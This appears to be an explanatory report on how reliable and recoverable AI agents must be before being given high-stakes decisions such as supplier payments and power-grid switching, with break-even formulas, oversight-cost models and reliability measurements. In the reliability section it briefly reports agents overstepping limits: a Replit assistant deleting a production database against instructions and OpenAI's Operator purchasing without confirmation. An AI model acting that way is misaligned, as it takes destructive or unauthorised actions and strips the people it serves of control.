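# How reliable and recoverable an AI system must be before it is given high-stakes decisions

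## What it means to delegate a high-stakes decision to an AI system

An organisation delegates a decision to an AI system when it authorises the system to make the decision or carry it out, rather than only advise on it. Most of these systems are AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to look things up, change records, send messages and move money. Companies already use agents for work that is easy and inexpensive to check. It is harder to say how good an agent has to be before anyone should give it a decision where one mistake can lose millions or cut off power, and the answer depends at least as much on the decision as on the agent.

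A company might use the same agent to approve customer refunds of 50 dollars and to release supplier payments of 2 million dollars. Suppose that in both jobs the agent gets one decision in a hundred wrong, always by making a payment it should have refused, and that the company never recovers the money. Over 10,000 refunds, the company should expect to lose about 5,000 dollars. Over 100 supplier payments, it should expect about one mistake, which would lose it 2 million dollars.

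Most finance directors would accept the same error rate for the refunds that they would refuse for the payments. Each correct decision by the agent saves a few minutes of a clerk's time on a refund and perhaps an hour or two on a payment, but a wrong payment costs 40,000 times as much as a wrong refund. The break-even reliability, the success rate above which delegation gains more than it loses on average, is therefore far higher for the payments. Refund errors are also so numerous that their yearly total hardly varies, so the company can budget for them. Payment errors are harder to budget for because, with 100 large payments a year, the company may see no errors or three.

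Money is the simpler case, because the loss has an upper limit and falls mostly on the company that chose to use the agent. A harder case is an AI system that proposes switching operations on a power grid. Electricity can reach a city by many routes, and operators can steer it away from an overloaded line by opening or closing circuit breakers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* describes commercial software that searches for such changes, puts the switching steps in the right order and recommends them to the operator. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has a tool of this kind, and according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) even simple switching strategies could reduce congestion on lines by 10 to 20 percent. A bad proposal, if carried out, can instead overload a line. Protective equipment then disconnects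 that line, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and the fault may spread until it cuts power to whole towns, whose residents had no say in whether the operator should use AI.

### From advice to end-to-end delegation

Both jobs have the same steps: gather information, recommend, decide, act and check. For a supplier payment, the agent collects the invoice, purchase order and delivery note, and recommends paying or holding. Somebody decides, somebody releases the money, and somebody later compares the bank statement with the books. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree, so a company can have an agent gather all the information for a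 payment but not let it release the money. The paper's criteria for choosing the degree include how reliable the automation is and how serious its consequences are.

Delegation begins at the third step. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegating involves more than splitting up work, because the delegator also assigns authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome. When the delegate is an AI system, it can hold the authority, but a person has to be accountable. A company can authorize an agent to release a payment, but the agent cannot cover a resulting loss, so somebody at the company has to answer for the agent's decision.

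An AI system usually gains authority in stages. It first advises people, then acts only with a person's approval, then acts unless a person vetoes the decision. The last stage is end-to-end delegation, in which the system does the whole task, from gathering information to taking the final action, without human approval at any step.

| Level of authority | Supplier payment | Grid switching |
|---|---|---|
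| Advice | The agent compares the invoice with the order and recommends paying or holding. A clerk decides and pays. | The system lists switching options. An operator picks one and carries it out. |
| Approval by a person | The agent prepares the payment and releases it once a manager says yes. | The system prepares the sequence and runs it once the operator says yes. |
| Action with a human veto | The agent announces the payment and releases it at five o'clock unless a manager stops it. | The system announces the sequence and runs it after ten minutes unless the operator blocks it. |
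| End-to-end delegation | The agent reads the invoice, decides and pays. People see the payment in the records afterwards. | The system detects the overload, decides and switches. Operators see the new state of the grid on their screens. |

The difference between requiring a person's approval and giving them a veto matters when they are busy, asleep or on another call, because an agent that needs approval waits, while an agent under a veto goes ahead.

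*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats the level as a design choice, separate from what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult someone before every action, and a less capable one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. The paper also notes that an agent that asks for approval only before consequential actions has to recognise which actions those are. For payments, a company can avoid this problem by setting a dollar limit. A power grid has no such simple threshold, since the same switching operation may be harmless at night and dangerous on a hot afternoon.

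In late 2026, organisations stand on several of these rungs. Khuhro, an executive at the company that built the system used by California's grid operator, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that its agents take under eight minutes a night to go through more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service, and that human reviewers make the final decision. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, delegates more. It uses AI to activate control energy, the extra power that keeps generation and consumption in balance at short notice. The tool began as decision support that operators hardly used. Between January and May 2025 it went into service as an autopilot that selects and activates the energy by itself while operators keep an overview, as Steiner recounts in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* on the company's website. Switching by a language model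 is still at an earlier stage. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents an agent that disconnects lines and adjusts generators on a simulated network, then recalculates the power flow to see whether the fault has gone. Elsewhere, agents modify code and manage databases on their own. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) compiled a register of 536 tools that agents can call, including tools from the payment company Stripe, so the technical means to put an agent in charge of payments exist.

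### Stakes, reliability, judgement and recoverability

The stakes of a decision are the size of the loss if it is wrong, including losses to people outside the organisation. They depend on the particular decision, so one organisation will make both high-stakes and low-stakes decisions. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, contrasts a bank, where a failing model might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a failure might cut off power or water. That contrast depends on the decisions chosen, since a bank risks much more when it lets a model release large payments, and a utility risks very little when it lets one draft its newsletters.

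Reliability is how rarely, how consistently and how predictably a system fails under the conditions in which people use it. It differs from capability, which is what the system can do at its best. An agent that resolves a disputed invoice in one attempt out of five is capable of the task but too unreliable to be trusted with payments. A short program that pays only when the invoice, order and delivery note match to the cent is far less capable but may well be more reliable, because it passes every other case to a person.

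An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Imagine two agents that each get 2 percent of invoices wrong. One fails almost only on invoices in foreign currencies, so the company sends those to a clerk and lets the agent handle the rest. The other fails on a random 2 percent, and the company can't tell which. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowing their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They ask whether an agent behaves the same way when a task is repeated, whether it can handle small changes in its surroundings, whether its confidence predicts its success, and how bad its failures are. In their tests, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their examples of failures outside the laboratory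 include an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database against its instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both had looked capable in internal assessments.

One can count failures only where somebody can tell that a decision was wrong. Checking whether an invoice matches an order is easy. Checking whether it was right to pay a struggling supplier early, to keep it in business, is harder because there are reasons for and against it and the outcome may take a year to appear. Judgement, as distinct from reliability, is the quality of decisions that have no quick or agreed check of whether they were right. Some decisions about the power grid also require judgement. In dry, windy weather, some utilities switch off power lines to avoid starting wildfires. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable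 Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) covers how to choose further lines to disconnect after a shutoff so that fewer customers lose power. An optimisation program can calculate good answers, and the language model learns from them. No such program can settle whether to switch off the lines in the first place, which means weighing a fire that may never start against households that will certainly lose power. If no fire comes, people can still disagree about whether the shutoff prevented one.

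Recoverability is the extent to which people can detect and contain the harm from uncaught errors in time to undo it.

Recoverability is how far people can detect, contain and undo the harm from an error before it is too late. Detection comes first. A duplicate payment is a nuisance if the accounts department notices it the same afternoon, but the money is lost if an auditor finds it after the supplier has gone bankrupt. Pendleton and colleagues expect that as AI displaces staff in infrastructure, people will have fewer chances to step in or reverse course. Recoverability may therefore fall just as systems gain authority.

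### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

How fully a company can repair an AI agent's mistake depends first on the kind of action the agent took. An action is reversible if the company can undo it completely. For example, if the agent enters the wrong amount in a draft payment, a clerk can restore the old figure. An action is compensable if the company can't undo it but can offset it with a further action, which usually takes time or incurs fees. If the agent pays an honest supplier twice, the supplier can send the money back or set it against the next invoice. An action is irreversible if the company can neither undo nor offset it, as when the agent pays a fraudster who has sent in false bank details and the fraudster empties the account.

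*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses nearly the same three classes and adds a fourth for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. It traces the idea to 1980s database theory. It also classes an action as irreversible when offsetting it would be prohibitively expensive.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact reversal: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The draft payment meets all three. Once the money is sent, only the first condition still holds. The company has a full record of its earlier balance, but it cannot take the money back out of the other firm's account, and that firm has already received it.

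Researchers sometimes classify the same action differently. Tomašev and colleagues list sending an external email as irreversible, while Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Both can be right, because the class depends more on an action's consequences than on the command that caused it. A correction fixes a wrong delivery date but cannot undo the disclosure of another customer's bank details.

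The class also doesn't measure the stakes. A mistaken $50 refund may be as irreversible as a payment to a fraudster, but it hardly matters. A duplicate payment of $2 million is compensable, but a company that waits three weeks to get it back may be unable to pay wages in the meantime.

Most tasks have a commit point, a step after which an action takes effect in the world and nobody can simply cancel it. When an agent pays an invoice, reading the invoice, matching it and drafting the payment all come before this point, and mistakes there are easy to correct if someone finds them. The exact point depends on the bank, but a company can often withdraw an instruction that is waiting for tomorrow's run, and it cannot withdraw a payment that has settled. As Zhai and colleagues point out, a more capable model cannot reverse a settled payment either. It helps instead to change the tools or the order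 of work so that irreversible steps come later. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds that the software people use to supervise agents should mark the steps that nobody can take back, and should not offer an undo button that only appears to work.

On a power grid, the commit point is when the breaker opens. Until then, the operator can test the plan in simulation as often as time allows. Afterwards, the operator can usually reverse the switching by closing the breaker, but this may not restore power if neighbouring lines have tripped in the meantime. Even a quick restoration doesn't undo any harm to a patient whose home medical equipment stopped working.

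## How the cost of an error changes what an AI system is worth

Suppose an AI system gains its owner G dollars each time it decides correctly and loses L dollars each time it decides wrongly. If it is right with probability p, the average result of a decision is pG − (1 − p)L. That is above zero only when

p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability. It depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain, so a small decision and a large one can need the same success rate.

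If a correct refund decision saves a company 20 dollars in staff time and goodwill and a wrong one costs it 100 dollars, the break-even reliability is 100/120, or 83.3 percent. The company therefore gains on average even if its AI agent gets one refund in seven wrong. If a correct decision on a 2-million-dollar payment saves 200 dollars of staff time and a wrong one loses the whole sum, the break-even reliability is 2,000,000/2,000,200, or 99.99 percent, which allows one error in about 10,000 payments. An agent that errs once in a hundred decisions gains the company an average of 18.80 dollars per refund but loses it an average of 19,802 dollars per payment.

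The tolerable error rate is G/(G + L), which is close to G/L when the loss, L, is much larger than the gain, G. If the loss then grows tenfold and the gain stays the same, the tolerable error rate falls to about a tenth of what it was.

### Recovery can stand in for reliability

A company often gets some of its money back. If it recovers a share r of each loss, the remaining loss is (1 − r)L, and the threshold falls to (1 − r)L / (G + (1 − r)L). The thresholds for the 2 million dollar payment are as follows.

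| Share recovered | Loss that remains (dollars) | Break-even reliability | Errors the company can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,001 |
| 90% | 200,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,001 |
| 99% | 20,000 | 99.0% | 1 in 101 |
| 99.9% | 2,000 | 90.9% | 1 in 11 |

Recovering 99 percent of the money therefore helps the company as much as cutting the agent's error rate a hundredfold, and it may be much easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes a similar point with a rough formula for expected harm. The formula multiplies the probability of failure by the value at risk, the scope of what the agent may change without a human, and the number of further steps before somebody catches the failure. An organisation can reduce the last two without improving the model.

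But recovery also costs money. If lawyers and staff time come to 5,000 dollars per case, the loss at 99 percent recovery is 25,000 dollars and the threshold rises from 99.0 to 99.2 percent. The share recovered is also an average, and it depends mostly on how soon somebody notices the error. An average of 99 percent could mean that the company recovers 99 percent of every wrong payment, or that it recovers all of the money from 99 wrong payments and none from the hundredth. The threshold is the same in both cases, but in the second the company has to survive a loss of 2 million dollars.

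### The person the AI system replaces also makes mistakes

The break-even formula compares the agent with an alternative that never loses money. In practice, if the company keeps the agent away from payments, a clerk handles them, and clerks sometimes pay the wrong account too. Call the agent's error rate e(AI) and the clerk's e(H). Let S be the labour and time that the agent saves on each decision, and D the average cost of the delay while a decision waits for a person. If both kinds of error cost L after recovery, delegation is cheaper when

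e(AI) < e(H) + (S + D) / L

Suppose the clerk gets one large payment in 1,000 wrong, the agent saves 200 dollars, nothing is recoverable and delay costs nothing. The agent may then err on 0.11 percent of payments, about eleven times the limit given by the break-even formula. Of that, 0.1 percentage points come from the clerk's own error rate and only 0.01 from the labour saved. As the possible loss grows, (S + D)/L shrinks towards zero, so at the highest stakes the wages saved can't justify using an agent that is less accurate than the person.

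Delay can raise the tolerable error rate. If the supplier offers a 1 percent discount for payment within ten days, and a backlog makes the clerk miss it on one invoice in ten, waiting costs an average of 2,000 dollars per payment, and the tolerable rate rises to 0.21 percent. On a power grid, waiting can do much more harm, because an overloaded line may disconnect while the operator is still deciding what to do.

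Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a more general version of the same test, in which a firm should move a task to an AI agent only if the agent's risk-adjusted cost is below the person's. The person's cost includes errors, absence and staff turnover. The agent's includes unreliability, rule breaches, damage to the firm's reputation and the fixed cost of developing the system, spread over the number of times the firm uses it. This fixed cost matters for rare, large decisions. If connecting an agent to the company's accounts costs 50,000 dollars, that adds 5 dollars per decision in the first year for 10,000 refunds but 500 dollars for 100 large payments, so the payments agent would lose money that year even if it never made a mistake.

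Companies can overestimate how much an AI agent saves them. An agent that handles 90 percent of invoices doesn't save 90 percent of the work if the other 10 percent are the disputed ones that take up most of the clerk's week. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) therefore bases its estimate of labour saved on the share of the original work that these exceptions took up, rather than their share of cases. Checking also takes time. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who detects an AI error redoes the task from the beginning, so the company pays for the agent, the check and the repeat.

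The error rate and the saving also have to be measured under the same oversight policy. According to *READY or Not* (2026), both reliability and operating cost are properties of the people and the AI together under a given oversight policy, not of the agent alone. A business case can't combine the error rate of an agent whose every payment a manager reads with the labour cost of an agent that nobody watches, because that leaves out the cost of the manager's time.

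The formula above also assumes that human and AI errors cost the same, which is often wrong. Darapaneni and colleagues discuss a purchasing agent that acts on a vendor's misleading page. A clerk who misreads the page places one bad order, but the agent repeats the error in every order the page influences until someone corrects the page or stops the agent, which in their example takes forty orders. If the agent's typical misreading costs forty times as much as the clerk's, the agent has to misread forty times less often to do equally well.

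### How many actions can go unreviewed

A company doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of the choices in between. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, which is the chance of an error times the loss it causes. Errors spread because unreviewed actions build on earlier unreviewed actions, and β measures how strongly. The average cost per action is

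T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of review. The second is the cost of harm, which grows faster than a because of the spread. Setting the slope of T to zero gives the cheapest share to leave unreviewed:

a = (c − h) / (2βh)

If the result is negative, the company should review everything, and if it is above 1, it should review nothing.

The book calculates the best unreviewed share for three example agents, with β = 1.5. For a low-stakes agent, whose expected harm is "a third of review cost", the share should be 0.67. The book mistakenly gives 0.78, which corresponds to a harm-to-review-cost ratio of 0.3. It correctly gives 0.08 for a medium-stakes agent with a ratio of 0.8, and 0 for a high-stakes agent whose expected harm exceeds the cost of review. By the book's own formula, full autonomy is cheapest whenever the expected harm h is at or below c/(1 + 2β), which here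 is a quarter of the review cost c. This contradicts the book's conclusion that full autonomy is never worthwhile once errors spread.

In dollars, if one review costs 10 dollars, the model gives these costs per action.

| Expected harm per unreviewed action | Review everything | Review nothing | Best unreviewed share | Cost at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dollars | 10.00 | 5.00 | 100% | 5.00 |
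| 3 dollars | 10.00 | 7.50 | 78% | 7.28 |
| 8 dollars | 10.00 | 20.00 | 8% | 9.92 |
| 12 dollars | 10.00 | 30.00 | 0% | 10.00 |

The exact share matters less than one might expect from the formula. At 8 dollars of expected harm, finding the best share saves 8 cents per action compared with reviewing everything, while reviewing nothing doubles the cost. A company that can't tell whether its expected harm is 3 dollars or 8 could overspend by up to 2.72 dollars per action if it reviews everything, and by up to 10.08 dollars if it reviews nothing.

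An agent with a 1 percent error rate on the refunds causes an expected harm of 1 dollar per decision. If a review costs 5 dollars, the company should approve all the refunds without review. For the payments, the expected harm is 20,000 dollars and a review costs perhaps 100 dollars, so the company should review every one. It should still do so if it can recover 99 percent of the money, because the expected harm is then 200 dollars. Full autonomy would be the cheapest choice only if the company had both that recovery rate and an agent that errs on no more than one payment in 800.

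Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these parameters for a real system, so the model is better for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the share than for setting the share itself. The model also treats every action as equally risky, whereas a company would send the riskier ones to a reviewer. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend a separate level of autonomy for each class of action.

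The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share k, the numerator becomes c − kh. With a ratio of 0.8 and reviewers who catch half of the errors, the best unreviewed share rises from 8 to 25 percent. It rises because each review prevents less harm for the same price, even though the agent is no safer. The best unreviewed share also rises with c, the cost of a review. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying it rises as experts become scarcer and feedback takes longer, so firms have an incentive to deploy unverified work and let hidden risks build up.

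### When the average is the wrong guide

The analysis so far relies on averages. These are a reasonable guide when a company makes many similar decisions and can absorb each loss, but a poor one when a single loss can put it out of business.

An agent that gets one payment in 20,000 wrong, with the same gain of 200 dollars and loss of 2 million, would comfortably beat the break-even threshold and earn the company about 100 dollars per payment on average. Over ten years and 1,000 payments, its expected earnings would be about 100,000 dollars, with about a 5 percent chance of at least one wrong payment. Few owners of a firm with only 2 million dollars in reserve would accept that chance of bankruptcy for about 10,000 dollars a year.

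Economists often describe this reluctance with logarithmic utility, which values money by the logarithm of total wealth. Under it, losing half of one's wealth is as bad as doubling it is good, and losing everything is infinitely bad. A firm with reserves W should then delegate a payment only if

(1 − e) × ln(W + G) + e × ln(W − L) > ln(W)

where e is the agent's error rate. With the same payment, the highest acceptable error rate depends on how much the firm has to begin with.

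| Reserves | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 million dollars | 1 in 10,500 |
| 5 million dollars | 1 in 12,800 |
| 2.1 million dollars | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2 million dollars or less | none above zero |

For the richest firm in the table, the answer is nearly the same as the one based on averages. The firm with 2.1 million dollars should refuse the agent that errs once in 20,000 payments, even though that agent makes money on average. No agent is good enough for the firm with 2 million dollars unless the firm first limits the loss with insurance, a cap on payments or some way to get the money back. Logarithmic utility is only one way to describe attitudes to risk, and a more cautious owner would set stricter limits, but any rule that treats ruin as worse than a large bill leads to stricter limits than averages do.

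Small decisions can threaten a firm too if they go wrong together. Refund errors are easy to budget for only while they are independent. If a software update makes the agent approve 10,000 refunds it should have refused, the firm loses a million dollars, perhaps in one afternoon.

Averages also mislead when the loss falls on someone else. A switching decision might save a utility 2,000 dollars when it is right. When it is wrong, it might cost the utility 50,000 dollars in repairs and lost sales, and cost the customers who lose power 5 million dollars. The utility's break-even reliability is 96.2 percent if it counts only its own loss, and 99.96 percent if it includes its customers' losses. By ignoring those losses, the utility could accept about a hundred times as many errors as it would if it counted them. Economists call such a loss an externality, and the usual remedies are regulation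 beforehand or liability afterwards. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that liability works only if someone can trace the harm to whoever caused it, which is difficult when a vendor's web page, a language model and a company's own settings all contributed. Even 99.96 percent may be too low, because it lets the utility's savings offset losses to households that never agreed to the trade.

### One weak step can spoil the rest

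A payment involves several steps, and the value of doing one of them well depends on the others. Michael Kremer, an economist, built a model of this for human workers. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product needs n tasks. The quality q of a worker at a task is the expected share of the product's full value that survives that worker's effort, so a worker with a q of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and ruin the product otherwise. Leaving machinery and other capital aside, expected output is

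q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is output per worker when everybody performs perfectly. Since the qualities multiply, small flaws add up quickly. Ten steps at 99 percent give 90.4 percent overall, and ten at 95 percent give 59.9 percent. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to AI agents that delegate to each other. If each handoff loses 3 percent of what the user intended, a chain of five loses 14.1 percent and a chain of ten loses 26.3 percent.

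Because the success rates of the steps multiply, improving one step is also worth more when the others are reliable. Suppose an invoice passes through five steps and a better model raises the success rate of one of them from 90 to 99 percent. If the other four are at 99 percent, the share of invoices processed correctly rises by 8.6 percentage points. If they are at 80 percent, it rises by only 3.7 points. In Kremer's model, firms with good workers therefore pay the most for another good worker. In a version where the tasks follow one another, the best workers take the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of the figure to assistants and painted the face and hands himself. The reason to put the most reliable decision-maker last is even stronger for payments, because the last step sends the money.

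*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to AI. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and a machine can take over some of them at a given quality. The worker then has more time for the rest, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses.

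*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the newsletter writer aleximas, assumes that the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one of five equal tasks, the worker has 25 percent more time for each of the other four, and the product of their qualities rises by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.44. Output therefore rises as long as the machine does its task at least 41 percent as well as the worker did.

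That result doesn't carry over well to high-stakes work, where people are already accurate. A clerk who gets each of five steps right 99 percent of the time can't become 25 percent more accurate. Even if the extra time made the clerk perfect at the other four steps, the agent would need 95.1 percent accuracy at the fifth to match the clerk's original overall accuracy. Also, the worst outcome in Kremer's model is a worthless product, whereas a wrong payment loses the company 2 million dollars. If an error at any step leads to that loss, the break-even threshold applies to the whole chain. Each of ten equally reliable steps would then need a success rate of about 99.999 percent with no recovery, or about 99.9 percent with 99 percent recovery.

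The value of automating one step also depends on whether AI does the steps next to it. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may do best to automate several tasks at once, even when machines improve smoothly. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a related result with a different model, in which AI carries out unbroken chains of steps. A firm may give AI a step that people do better because that step is in the middle of a chain. In their data, as the model predicts, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. This helps explain why companies want end-to-end delegation, but it is also a reason for care, because the step that a person does better may be the one where an error does the most harm.

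### Do some tasks need a success rate above 98 percent?

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI models can do, suggested that some "reliability-critical and poorly verifiable" tasks need success rates of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. His remark appears in METR's note on the limits of its own measurements (METR, 2026). Kwa was warning against a misreading of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. A model with a four-hour time horizon can't simply take over every task shorter than that.

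Kwa doesn't derive the figure, but the break-even formula shows when it holds. A 98 percent threshold means that an error costs 49 times as much as a success gains. Plenty of office work could plausibly fall near that ratio, such as filing a tax form when a correct filing saves 100 dollars and a wrong one costs 4,900 dollars in penalties and corrections. The remark is therefore right about some tasks, but 98 percent is not a general standard. It is stricter than necessary for the refund, which breaks even at 83.3 percent, and much too lenient for the unrecoverable payment, where a 2 percent error rate would lose an average of about 40,000 dollars per payment.

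Both of Kwa's conditions matter. A task is reliability-critical when L is large compared with G. If the task is also hard to verify, errors go unnoticed and the company recovers little of the loss. If checking costs little, the required success rate can fall sharply. Suppose an agent writes a small program, an automatic test reliably shows whether it works, and nobody uses it until it passes. If a failed attempt costs 2 dollars and a working program is worth 100 dollars, the agent only has to succeed about one time in fifty to break even.

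The success rate an agent needs can also depend on how often a person doing the same work makes mistakes. If the clerk errs 1 percent of the time and an error costs 100 times what the agent saves per case, an agent with a 98 percent success rate breaks even. If the clerk errs only 0.1 percent of the time, the agent needs a 98.9 percent success rate to break even. Kwa adds that an AI system that needs half as many human interventions may not save half the labour, because its remaining failures tend to be more complicated. If each one takes a person twice as long to fix, no labour is saved.

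## How reliability is measured and how reliable AI agents are

The break-even formula requires a success rate, which AI developers usually publish as the average share of test tasks that an agent completes. Two agents with the same average can suit different jobs. Suppose a company receives ten kinds of invoice in equal numbers, and agents A and B each get 80 percent of the invoices right. Agent A always gets eight kinds right and the other two wrong, while agent B gets each kind right 80 percent of the time.

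### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Distinguishing these agents requires repeated attempts at the same task. Researchers summarise the results with two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it completes every time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. With five attempts at each kind of invoice, the agents should score as follows.

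| | Average success | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

Pass@k is the right measure if failed attempts do little harm and a reliable check picks out a successful one, as with the small program that nobody uses until it passes its test. It doesn't suit payments, because even a failed attempt sends the money.

Agents A and B are equally accurate. Each agent has a 33 percent chance of making no mistake on five invoices drawn at random. Agent A's only advantage is that its failures are predictable, so the company can send the two kinds of invoice it gets wrong to a clerk.

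Real agents are somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that when four attempts must all succeed, the length of task that agents manage half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single attempt.

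### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues treat repeatability as one of four dimensions of reliability, and measure these dimensions with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same actions and cost the same | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task |
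| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks set rules | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of violations |

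Agent A scores 1 on the consistency formula and agent B scores 0.36. An agent that failed every time would also score 1, so the consistency score is of little use without the success rate.

Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is its ability to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The researchers measure discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. An agent that gets 90 percent of invoices right and reports 90 percent confidence in all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk find the wrong ones. Another agent might report 60 percent confidence in every correct invoice and 50 percent in every wrong one. Its calibration is poor, but the company could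 delegate every invoice above 55 percent to it without making a wrong payment.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Their separate safety score has some of the same weakness. It gives a minor violation a severity of 0.25 and a major one a severity of 1, so an agent that commits minor violations in 4 percent of tasks and one that commits major violations in 1 percent both score 0.99. These weights treat a major violation as four times as severe as a minor one, but a wrong 2-million-dollar payment costs 40,000 times as much as a wrong 50-dollar refund. A company would therefore need to use weights based on its own losses.

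The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They ran each agent on every task five times. Where the settings allowed it, they turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so that any remaining variation came from the computing itself. They also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with 20 percent probability, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

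Consistency was low across all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Most agents still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instruction. This matters for an agent that reads suppliers' emails, since the company can't control how suppliers write.

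Newer models, particularly Anthropic's, were much better calibrated. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The newest models also broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation for all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The refund agent in the earlier examples would handle transactions like these.

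These results come from a small sample. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 and ran each one five times, for 130 attempts per model. That is enough to show that an agent is inconsistent, but far too few attempts to show that it errs only once in 10,000 payments. Faulty tasks also distort the measurements. The agents looked better calibrated on the 26 tasks than on the full 50, because a wrong answer key makes a confident and correct agent look overconfident. The researchers used one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each set of tasks, and another might give different results.

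Stronger models have also appeared since, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both and four other models on work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The test measured the quality of the work, so it doesn't show whether the new models are more consistent.

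### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known measure of how success falls as tasks get longer. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. For some tasks it has to estimate this time instead. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to their results:

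p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Putting p = 0.8 into the formula gives the 80 percent horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

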